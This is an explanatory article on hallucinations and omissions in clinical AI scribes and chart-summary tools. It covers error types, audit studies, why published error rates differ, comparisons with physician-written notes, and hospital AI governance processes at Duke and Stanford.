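# Hallucination safeguards for generative AI in clinical care, and why they changed hospital AI governance

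## What a hallucination is in a clinical tool

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound. The kind that matters most in clinics is the large language model, which learns from a large amount of text and then generates its own piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. Hospitals and general practices now use these models to write up consultations, summarise long records, draft replies to patients and answer clinicians' questions. The output reads smoothly even when it reports a symptom nobody mentioned, an examination nobody performed or a drug nobody prescribed.

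Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a statement of fact in an AI output that is false or unsupported by the source it should reflect. Medicine has no settled definition, though. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 publications, only five of them empirical, and found the term used for fabricated content, factual errors, conflict with a source, faulty reasoning and invented citations. A hospital that wants to prevent or count these errors has to distinguish between them.

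### The four main uses

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A chart summary tool condenses entries in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, results, prescriptions and letters. A message-drafting tool writes a reply to a patient's question from an online portal, for the clinician to edit. Chat tools answer typed questions. Some companies build chat tools for clinicians, but staff may also type patient information into general-purpose chatbots that were not designed for clinical use.

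For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked US doctors in January and February 2026 which uses of AI they had adopted in their practice. It received 1,342 answers.

| Use | Nearest item in the AMA survey | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | Documentation of billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | Generation of chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
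| Drafted messages | Draft responses to patient portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Chat tools | Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |

Two of the rows are loose matches. The documentation item covers billing codes as well as notes, and doctors were not asked which product they used for research, so 39% is not a count of chatbot users. The AMA's headline figure of 81% for doctors using AI at work includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered; 72% named at least one. All of these figures are self-reported and probably low by now. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which physicians' use had risen sharply over the year, with many consulting AI on medical literature and clinical decisions.

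*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) used data from Epic, the largest US supplier of health record software, and found that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic (62.6%) had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025. This count is generous because it includes health systems that were still installing the product and treats every hospital in a system as an adopter if the system adopted it. After adjustment for size, workload and other characteristics, adoption was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones.

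How widely clinicians use scribes in England is much less clear. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, from The Next Web, reports that 27 different scribes are in use across the National Health Service (NHS), but the number of products is a poor guide to how many clinicians use them. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and published it in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any scribe, but the poll can't show whether their clinicians used none or did not mention it.

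### From a conversation to a note

Scribes go by several names. NHS England prefers "ambient scribing" in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, and others say "ambient AI" or "ambient voice technology". The typical process has four steps.

1. A phone, computer or room microphone records the conversation.
2. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript.
3. A large language model receives the transcript along with instructions and a template (history, examination, assessment and plan, for instance) and writes the note. Some installations also supply details from the patient's record, such as name and sex.
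4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and it enters the record. Letters to the patient or to other doctors may come from the same material.

Errors can enter at the second step and again at the third. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these errors in *One note in three*. They ran 142 test consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. Some consultations were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and others were scripts written by the researchers. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin emollient, but Scribe C's note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The error could have happened when the speech was transcribed or when the note was written, and readers can't tell which from the finished note.

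Early concern focused on speech recognition. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence. Whisper also generates text by predicting a likely continuation, and it invented more for speakers with longer silences. These results come from 2023 versions of one product, tested on research interviews, so they do not provide an error rate for the scribes now on sale.

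Evidence since then points at least as much to the writing step. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, Scribe A worked from finished transcripts instead of audio, and 60 of its 282 notes still contained at least one verified failure, so perfect speech recognition would not have made the notes error-free. Scribes B and C, which worked from replayed audio, failed in a larger share of their notes, but the three products differed in too many other ways for that gap to measure the effect of transcription errors. *The double-edged sword* (Dawood, 2025) describes a consultation in which the scribe's summary told the patient to continue Prozac, an antidepressant, although the drug appeared in neither the conversation nor the scribe's own transcript.

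### Why fluent text can lack support

A language model learns by predicting text. During training it receives a passage, estimates what comes next, and undergoes a small adjustment towards the piece that really came next, over and over. In use it runs the same prediction forward. If *s* stands for the transcript and instructions, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ for the successive pieces of the note, the probability that the model assigns to the whole note is

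$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid s, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Each factor measures how likely the next piece is, given the source and the draft so far, but not whether *s* contains evidence for it. The most likely piece is often supported by the source, because a transcript that states a dose makes that dose by far the most likely thing to write. When the source is garbled or omits a detail, the model still has to continue, and the most likely continuation then reflects the thousands of similar documents in its training data more than this patient. Each factor also depends on the draft so far, so an early wrong guess makes later text that agrees with it more likely.

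Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that models are trained to produce the most likely output, and that likelihood correlates with truth but is not the same thing. They expect the two to differ most in fields such as medicine, where rare events matter a great deal. Later training, in which people rate the model's answers, improves its behaviour but can also reward answers for sounding convincing. It is still unclear how much each cause contributes, and Heydari and Alavi describe the precise mechanisms as not fully understood.

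In the clearest example, a clinician on a test telephone call said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found 42 failures of this sort, from 10 consultations, in the notes of Scribes B and C. A plausible explanation, which the audit did not test, is that clinical notes nearly always list findings under an examination heading, so the scribes generate them. The researchers also found that when a name was inaudible or a patient's sex was not stated, the scribes often supplied one and kept it for the rest of the note. They did not count how often a scribe flagged the gap instead.

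### Five kinds of error

Invented content has no basis in the source. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another patient, whose name was inaudible, was recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Other AI tools also invent content. Fortune (2025) reported on an NHS patient whose record, written with an AI tool from the company Anima Health, contained invented symptoms, a false diagnosis of diabetes and a fictitious "Health Hospital".

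A wrong detail is a hallucination that alters something real from the consultation. In one test consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg up to four times daily, half the dose. Other notes attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, recorded an ECG as done in clinic that day when it had yet to be booked, and described swollen, red knees as having no swelling or redness. Errors like the last one are the most dangerous, because a single "no" or "denies" reverses the meaning of a sentence that still looks ordinary.

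An omission is clinically relevant information that was in the source but is missing from the output. For example, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but Scribe A's note included only the advice and left out the diagnosis, so a later reader would find a plan with no stated reason. Omissions are not hallucinations, because they add no false statement, so they need a separate count. A reviewer can catch inventions by checking each sentence of the note against the transcript. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to go through the transcript and check that the clinically relevant information appears in the note.

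An unsupported inference goes a step beyond the evidence. In one case, the patient said the pain "started yesterday" and the note gave a calendar date. In another, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as issued prescriptions. Unlike inventions, these errors can be traced to something in the source. Some inferences are reasonable, since a scribe with access to the visit date can work out the date of "yesterday". Reviewers disagree about where reasonable inference stops, and their disagreement substantially affects published error rates.

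The last kind of hallucination starts with a false premise in a clinician's question or a patient's record, such as an old mistaken diagnosis, which the model repeats as fact or builds on. Researchers test for this with made-up diseases. In one urology study that Heydari and Alavi summarise, a question mentioned an invented condition called "Aadhises", and a system that first looked up relevant documents recognised that the disease was not real and declined to answer. This single example shows that a tool can pass such a test, but it is little evidence of how often tools do. A false premise in a real chart will also usually be a common disease that the patient does not have, rather than an invented one.

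Published audits often sort errors differently, most commonly into four classes: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Addition corresponds roughly to invented content, and unsupported inferences are classed as either addition or wrong output. The scheme has no separate class for false premises.

### Unfaithful to the source, or false about medicine

Behind these categories are two separate questions. One is whether the source supports the statement; the degree to which it does so for every statement in an output is the output's groundedness. The other is whether the statement is true, of this patient or of medicine in general. One classification in Heydari and Alavi's review draws a similar line between "input-conflicting" hallucinations, which contradict what the user supplied, and "fact-conflicting" ones, which contradict established knowledge. (It adds "context-conflicting"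 for text that contradicts the model's own earlier output.)

A sentence in a clinical note can be medically plausible and still misreport the consultation. One note recorded half the paracetamol dose the clinician had prescribed. The lower dose is also an acceptable regimen, so a pharmacist reading the note alone would not notice the error. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the advice had been given that day. Aspirin does have risks, but nobody had explained them.

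An output can also match its source and still be false. If a patient says that antibiotics cure colds, a note that reports this as the patient's belief is faithful and correct, but a note that states it as fact repeats a falsehood from the transcript. A chart summary that carries forward a diagnosis entered in error years ago may match its source word for word. Automatic checks that compare the summary with its source will pass it. Checks against a medical reference would also pass it if the diagnosis is a real disease, because the error is about the patient, not the disease. Only someone who knows the patient or finds a contradicting entry is likely to object.

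Some statements fail on both counts. Scribe C changed a temperature reading that a patient had taken at home to 13.7°C and entered it among the clinic's own observations.

Whether that temperature counts as a hallucination depends on the definition, which is disputed. Granstedt and colleagues, who work in the device laboratories of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), propose to define a hallucination in any medical device as a *plausible* error. Their scheme places errors on two axes, impact and plausibility, and counts those above a plausibility threshold as hallucinations. A hallucination can then be impactful or benign, but an error that is obvious and traceable to a known fault doesn't count as one. By that standard, the halved dose would clearly be a hallucination, while 13.7°C would hardly qualify, at least with a clinician reading.

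The definition is a proposal by agency scientists, not an FDA rule, but there is a good argument for including plausibility in it. People tend to catch obvious errors, so a tool that makes fewer errors could still do more harm if its errors are harder to spot. Plausibility depends on the reader, though. The same sentence can fool a patient but not a doctor, or fool every doctor except the one who knows the case, and the proposal doesn't explain how to measure plausibility. For a hospital that wants to count errors, checking whether the source supports each statement is more workable, and plausibility is a reason to worry more about some errors than others.

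### How much an error matters

Errors of the same kind can differ in seriousness. An invented name may briefly confuse the reader or attach the note to the wrong person, and a missing sentence may have contained small talk or the patient's allergy. Most careful audits therefore grade severity separately from the kind of error. Fox and colleagues grade an error as critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it degrades the record without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence.

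They graded 476 of 617 verified errors as critical, 140 as supporting and one as peripheral. Earlier stages of the audit had already removed most of the trivial candidates, so these figures don't show that three quarters of all scribe errors are dangerous. The grading is also inexact. When a physician regraded 20 of the errors blind, 16 grades matched and four were higher. The audit's two measures gave different results for invented calendar dates. The AI reviewers rated 2 of 44 as highly important, while the clinical grading put 12 of the same 44 in the critical class. An invented date can matter when someone needs to know how long a symptom has lasted. Granstedt and colleagues note more generally that a benign hallucination can become an impactful one once a later decision relies on it.

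### The Healthwatch cases

Healthwatch began its research after patients told local branches that scribes were putting errors in their records. Besides the poll, it collected 44 stories through a short survey open to anyone, which can show what goes wrong but not how often. The poll found the public almost evenly divided on the NHS rollout, with 38% in support and 37% against, though strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21% to 11%. It also found that 69% would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the text.

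The Guardian reported the best-known case, which The Next Web retells. A patient in England read in an AI-written document that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination". The scribe invented nothing, but by omitting "null" it left a positive statement that the source contradicts. The error is therefore a wrong detail and a hallucination under the definition above. It is critical by any grading, and plausible enough to meet the FDA scientists' definition too.

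In a second case, the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another of a similar name. This is again a wrong detail, and the similar names suggest a speech-recognition error but don't prove one. In a third case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction that the patient request a repeat prescription of migraine medicine. This is an omission, not a hallucination, though it could still leave the patient without medicine.

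The Prozac instruction comes from Dawood's own experience as a trainee GP in London, published in August 2025, before the Healthwatch research. It is often cited with these cases, and The Next Web wrongly lists it among the watchdog's findings. It is also the only one of the four that is a hallucination in the strictest sense, content with no origin in the conversation. The Next Web concludes that nobody in these cases "was misled by a hallucinated fact" and that the scribes had only rendered real sentences slightly wrong, which fits the demyelination result and the swapped drug but not the Prozac instruction.

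In one story on Healthwatch's page, a patient who was also a healthcare professional found a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary and had it corrected. The service told the patient it was "a typo". The error could have been an invention, an omitted negative or an inference from something the doctor said, and nobody can tell which without the recording or the transcript. Such stories also don't show whether scribes have made records worse, because clinicians' own notes contain errors too, and Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI-written notes contain more.

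## How hallucinations are counted, and why published rates disagree

Reported hallucination rates for AI-written medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies in this field. Some of the spread comes from differences in tools and tasks, but a good deal comes from how each team counted, so two careful teams could read the same notes and publish rates several times apart.

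### What a rate depends on

An error rate depends on the unit counted. If one sentence in a thirty-sentence note is wrong, the error rate is about 3% by sentence and 100% by note. A patient with ten notes on file is also more likely to have an error in at least one of them than a patient with a single note. Other units are used in the earlier scribe audits that Fox and colleagues compare. Anderson and colleagues give a figure of 26.3% of note elements, and Kernberg and colleagues give 23.6 errors per case. Neither figure can be converted directly into the share of notes that contain an error.

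The reviewer also needs a reference to compare the output with. For a scribe, this is usually a transcript. If the scribe gets a drug name wrong in its own transcript and reviewers check the note against that transcript, the two will match and reviewers won't count the error. For a hospital summary, the reference is the record, which may be incomplete or out of date. In a pilot of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts hospital summaries overnight, missing information was the most common problem. But epocrates reports that many of the missing items concerned events after the draft or results stored outside the clinical notes. These items count as omissions if the reference is what the doctor knew by morning, but not if it is what the model received. A typed medical question may have no source document, in which case reviewers rely on expert opinion.

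Reviewers notice different things and disagree about what counts as an error. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In another study, Bergman and colleagues examined a scribe made by their own company. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%.

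Even a single reviewer needs a standard for borderline cases, such as a reasonable inference that nobody said aloud. Vachhani and colleagues, who also work for a vendor, cut the flagged rate on the same set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% just by accepting clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

### Counting by the sentence

The 1.47% at the bottom of the range matches the result in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, to write notes, mainly from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, 450 notes in all, with different prompts and workflows.

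Fifty doctors checked the notes, two to each note, for £5 a note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They then marked a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

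| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Of these, major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a hallucination was much more likely to be major. That is true of individual errors, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, so a hospital that counted only hallucinations would miss most of the serious errors. The 3.45% omission rate also makes omissions look rarer than they are, because its denominator includes every greeting and aside in the transcript. The doctors found about 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones per note.

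Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, which contradicted a clinically relevant fact. In 17% the model mixed unrelated topics, and in 10% it supplied a cause that nobody had given. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). Errors in the plan are a particular concern because it often contains instructions that colleagues or the patient will act on. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the current problem, 35% the patient's medical, drug, family or social history, and only 10% the explanation and plan.

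Changing the prompt could greatly increase or reduce errors. Between experiments 3 and 8, the researchers switched to a different note template, told the model to include important negative findings, and let it enter "unknown" where the transcript gave no status for a problem. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74. Both prompts forbade the model to add anything the transcript did not mention, so that instruction alone was not enough to prevent hallucinations.

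In experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor ones rose from 5 to 29, and major omissions roughly doubled to 47. In another series, which produced structured output for health record software, successive prompt changes reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 but total hallucinations only from 4 to 3.

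With 25 notes per experiment, a fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the jump to 25 major hallucinations or the disappearance of 61 major omissions. Several parts of the prompt changed at once between experiments 3 and 8, so it's unclear which of them helped.

The 1.47% is therefore an average over set-ups that nobody would deploy together. Experiment 5 alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The researchers' list of 18 experiments includes one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that started from a deliberately bad note. Every author worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts, and the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers base their claim of "sub-human" error rates mainly on comparing their best set-ups with an earlier study's count of errors in human-written notes.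 Different reviewers made that count, using their own standard.

### From a sentence rate to a note rate

A clinician signs a whole note, so the more useful number is the chance that a note contains at least one hallucination. Suppose each sentence has probability *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others. A sentence is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and a note of *n* sentences is entirely clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hallucination is what remains:

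$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged 29 sentences. With *p* = 0.0147 and *n* = 30,

$$1-(0.9853)^{30} \approx 1-0.641 = 0.359$$

or about 36% of notes. A rate that sounds negligible by the sentence means more than one note in three. For major hallucinations alone, *p* is 84/12,999, or about 0.0065, and the same calculation gives 18% of notes. Length matters a lot here. At 1.47% per sentence, a ten-sentence note has a 14% chance of a hallucination and a sixty-sentence note 59%, so a wordier scribe will look worse by the note even if its sentences are just as reliable.

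The assumption of independence is wrong because errors cluster. A model that guesses a patient's sex in the first line will usually repeat the guess. A poor recording can spoil many sentences in one note and none in the next. A template with an examination heading can produce several invented findings at once. For the same total number of errors, clustering means that fewer notes contain one, so the formula usually gives too high a figure.

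Some of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues counted occurred in the same note. The 54 in experiment 5 came from a set of 25 notes, so they affected at most 25. Even if each of the other 137 was in a different note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) contained a hallucination. Any clustering in the other experiments would lower that share.

Fox and colleagues show more directly that errors cluster. They verified 618 errors across 565 notes, an average of 1.09 per note, but the median note had none and the worst had 18. Errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes, whereas about two thirds would have had at least one if the errors had been scattered at random.

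Some of the difference comes from double counting, because several of the audit's searches could report the same error. After merging duplicates, the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, which would affect 37% of notes if spread at random. On that estimate, the formula is only about six percentage points too high. Merging errors by similarity of wording, a cruder method, leaves between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which implies stronger clustering.

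### One note in three

The main result of the three-scribe audit by Fox and colleagues is a failure rate of 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Omissions and misplaced text also count as failures, so this is not purely a hallucination rate.

The researchers reached their figure in three stages. First, a language model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 candidates. The same model then discarded those it classified as unimportant, which left 5,898. Finally, two models from different companies checked each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they had a defensible reason. A third model decided when their verdicts differed. About one in ten candidates remained.

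Models used this way are called LLM judges. Here they were used only to measure errors, not to catch them in daily use. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates discarded at the second stage, and later stages could not recover errors that all twelve searches had missed.

The same scribes' overall failure rate also depended on the mix of consultations. Of the notes from the UK mock consultations, which Asgari and colleagues also used, 43.4% contained a verified failure. The figure was 28.3% for simulated US visits and lower for the scripts the researchers wrote themselves.

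None of the scribes received a patient record, so they made some errors that would be less likely in a hospital where the software fills in the patient's name, sex and visit date. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without two groups of errors, keeping every note in the denominator. Removing 93 findings of invented names or sexes lowered the rate from 31.3% to 27.3%, and removing another 44 findings of invented calendar dates lowered it to 24.8%. The two groups made up 22% of the findings and were the only errors in 37 of the 177 notes with a verified failure.

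They warn against reading 24.8% as the rate in real use. Access to the patient's record might not prevent every error in the two groups, and it might prevent some errors outside them. It could also create a new problem when the record and the conversation disagree, which the audit did not test. After the adjustment, Scribe B replaced Scribe C as the worst product, though neither gap was large enough to be meaningful.

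Scribes B and C reported physical examinations for telephone calls, and a patient record would do less to prevent these errors. The 42 findings of this kind amount to about 13 distinct errors once duplicates are merged. The audit shows that scribes make this error but not how often, because nobody knows how many of the 142 consultations took place by telephone.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. This is decent evidence that most of the 618 are real errors, though the samples are small and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals are 77% and 76%.

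The two clinicians saw 13 candidates that the models had rated as highly important but then rejected, and judged every one a real error. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a suspected error. The checks can't separate these explanations, because the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw and none of the 46 was a deliberate false alarm. Including a few obviously baseless candidates in each sample would have helped to separate them.

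### The same errors under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their own strictness had contributed. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had one of the two models review them again, changing only the instruction and keeping the evidence and settings the same.

The model was originally told to reject a candidate if it could defend the note as a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial, and to reject it when uncertain. The new instruction was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

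| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Milder model alone | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone | Would a reviewer want it corrected? | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld 902 candidates that the same model had previously rejected, and dropped none that it had upheld. Replacing the stricter model with the milder one, while keeping the strict instruction, roughly doubled the share of notes flagged. Adding the second model and the tiebreak to the stricter model made almost no difference. A few sentences in the prompt therefore affected the results far more than using a panel of models from rival companies.

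Much of the gap comes from minor problems. The panel upheld 4.3% of candidates about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is worth moving, but few people would call it a failure of the scribe. The gap can't all be trivial, though, because the clinicians considered 13 of the refused candidates genuine. 31.3% is probably too low an estimate of the share of notes with something a doctor would want to correct, and 96.5% includes many problems that hardly matter. The experiment doesn't show where the right figure lies between them, and there may not be a single one, because a busy clinic and a coroner would reasonably set different thresholds.

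All these percentages also depend on which candidates the searches proposed, and the researchers ran the panel only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and have a commercial interest in persuading people that evaluation is hard. But they published the prompts, model versions and verdicts, which vendors rarely do, and the two vendor studies by Bergman and by Vachhani and colleagues found shifts in the same direction.

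A hospital can learn little from an error rate in a supplier's brochure without knowing how errors were defined and what instructions the reviewers followed. Rates from two suppliers are comparable only if the same reviewers applied the same standard to the same consultations.

### Why omissions dominate some audits and not others

The review standard also changes which errors appear most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23.1% in their own, even though they searched hard for omissions and flagged 1,284 possible ones.

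The reviewers upheld 6.1% of the candidate omissions, compared with 24.6% of the candidate fabrications. A fabrication is relatively easy to confirm because the transcript either contains the statement or doesn't. Confirming an omission requires judging whether the missing information mattered, and a reviewer instructed to refute candidates can nearly always argue that it didn't.

Omission counts also depend on where in the note a fact must appear. Of 40 refused omissions that a model re-examined, ten had been refused because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some audits would still count an omission if the fact was missing from the section where a reader would look for it, such as a penicillin allergy mentioned in the history but not in the allergy field.

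The audits' results are much closer when they use the same unit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues cite its finding of accidental omissions in 18% of notes alongside the 15.4% in their own audit. The similarity may be partly luck, since the pilot relied on physicians judging their own notes from memory, while the audit used AI models reading transcripts. Still, the two studies seem to roughly agree if one compares 15.4% with 18%, but not if one compares 23.1% with 86%.

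### Counting single claims in a chart summary

Hallucinations in chart summaries can also be counted per factual claim. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool inside Epic's health record software across seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York. The tool had produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated checker that split each summary into single claims and flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries as hallucinated. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results.

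With about 60 claims per summary, a rate of 11.79% means an average of roughly seven flagged claims in each. That is much worse than the headline suggests, since it could be read as saying that about one summary in eight contains a hallucination. If flagged claims occurred independently, virtually every summary would contain at least one. They would have to be extremely clustered for only one summary in eight to contain any.

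The 11.79% rate is uncertain, partly because the researchers validated the checker on only five summaries after developing it on 30. On the 295 claims in those five, the checker agreed with physicians 96.95% of the time. The remaining 3% is about a quarter of the rate it reported, so the true rate could be nearer 9% if the disagreements were mostly false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were mostly misses. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the checker works for unusual patients. Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as "fabricated", which is probably too strong, since a checker of this kind may also flag wrong details and unsupported inferences.

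The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This figure is not an omission rate, though Yesil Science presents it as ignoring more than 94% of the record. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes is duplicated, so a summary could skip many notes and lose little. It could also miss the key diagnosis by skipping a single note.

Repeating the request often changed the answer, and only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. An error count therefore covers one set of outputs, and another set generated from the same records would contain partly different errors.

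### Comparison with notes that doctors write

None of these rates compares AI notes with doctors' own. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, the AI scribe Suki wrote one note from the recording and a specialist physician wrote another. Two clinicians rated every pair without knowing which note was the AI's. They flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

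The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content. They did not count the errors or grade their severity, so a note with one doubtful phrase scores the same as a note with an invented diagnosis. Since the same reviewers applied the same question to both sets of notes, the difference of 11 percentage points is more informative than either rate alone. The physicians' notes also scored slightly higher on overall quality, 4.25 against 4.20 out of 5, yet the reviewers preferred the AI note more often, 47% to 39%. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and less succinct.

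The physicians in this comparison had not seen the patients and wrote from the recording and transcript, as the scribe did. That makes the test fair, but 20% is not the error rate of a doctor who was in the room. One physician wrote all the notes for each specialty, so one careless writer could have shifted the result. The researchers used only recordings that contained nothing that could identify the patient, and they excluded very poor audio. The notes date from October 2024. Suki's maker employed at least one of the researchers, which would normally raise a suspicion of bias in its favor, but its product came out worse on hallucinations.

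Other comparisons had mixed results. In the experiment where clinicians wrote notes from transcripts, Asgari and colleagues found that the clinicians' notes had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covered 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to passages from the paper quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, the AI narratives contained more omissions and inaccuracies, but physicians' narratives were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors.

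They offer two explanations for the physicians' share. Doctors may misremember what happened during the stay, or may know something true that nobody had yet written in the notes. A reviewer who has only the notes would mark that true statement as a hallucination.

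## Why governance built for predictive models did not fit

Before AI wrote notes, most of the AI that hospitals oversaw was predictive models, which output a score, a class or an alert but no free text. A typical one estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital's implementation governance is the committees, tests, approvals and monitoring by which it decides whether and how to use such a tool.

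Two American health systems have described their AI governance processes in detail. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, describe the process at Duke Health in North Carolina, which had been adding models to its portfolio since January 2021 and managed 52 by the time they wrote. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe the assessment that Stanford Health Care in California requires for every AI system proposed for deployment. FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models.

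### One sepsis alert, from committee to monitoring

Duke's sepsis alert, Sepsis Watch, was in use before the oversight process took on its first models, so it did not go through every step below. Together, the Duke and Stanford accounts show the steps a new sepsis alert would face.

At Stanford, the clinician, researcher or vendor who wants the tool brings it to a data science team. The team establishes what problem the alert would solve and diagrams who would do what when it fires. It then simulates whether staff could keep up, projects the costs, and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems. A committee of senior leaders reads the report and recommends whether to go further. Two of the first six proposals had reached implementation when Callahan and colleagues wrote. One that had not was a model to identify hospital-acquired sepsis, which would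 have affected about 2,700 patients a year. The project needed outside funding because the cost of the cases the model would miss was so high relative to the benefit of those it would catch.

Duke divides oversight of clinical algorithms between a main committee and three specialised subcommittees, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The committees follow a model from development until the hospital stops using it.

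The next step is local validation, in which the hospital tests the model on its own patients. Staff first run the model on past records and compare each prediction with what happened. Then they run it silently, on live patients but with its output hidden from the ward. Stanford's team uses this period to check that the data arrive as expected, that the scores resemble those from past records, and that neither changes during the trial. *DEPLOYR*, which describes Stanford's software for running models in its live record system, reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results. It concludes that hospitals need such trials because performance on live patients varies.

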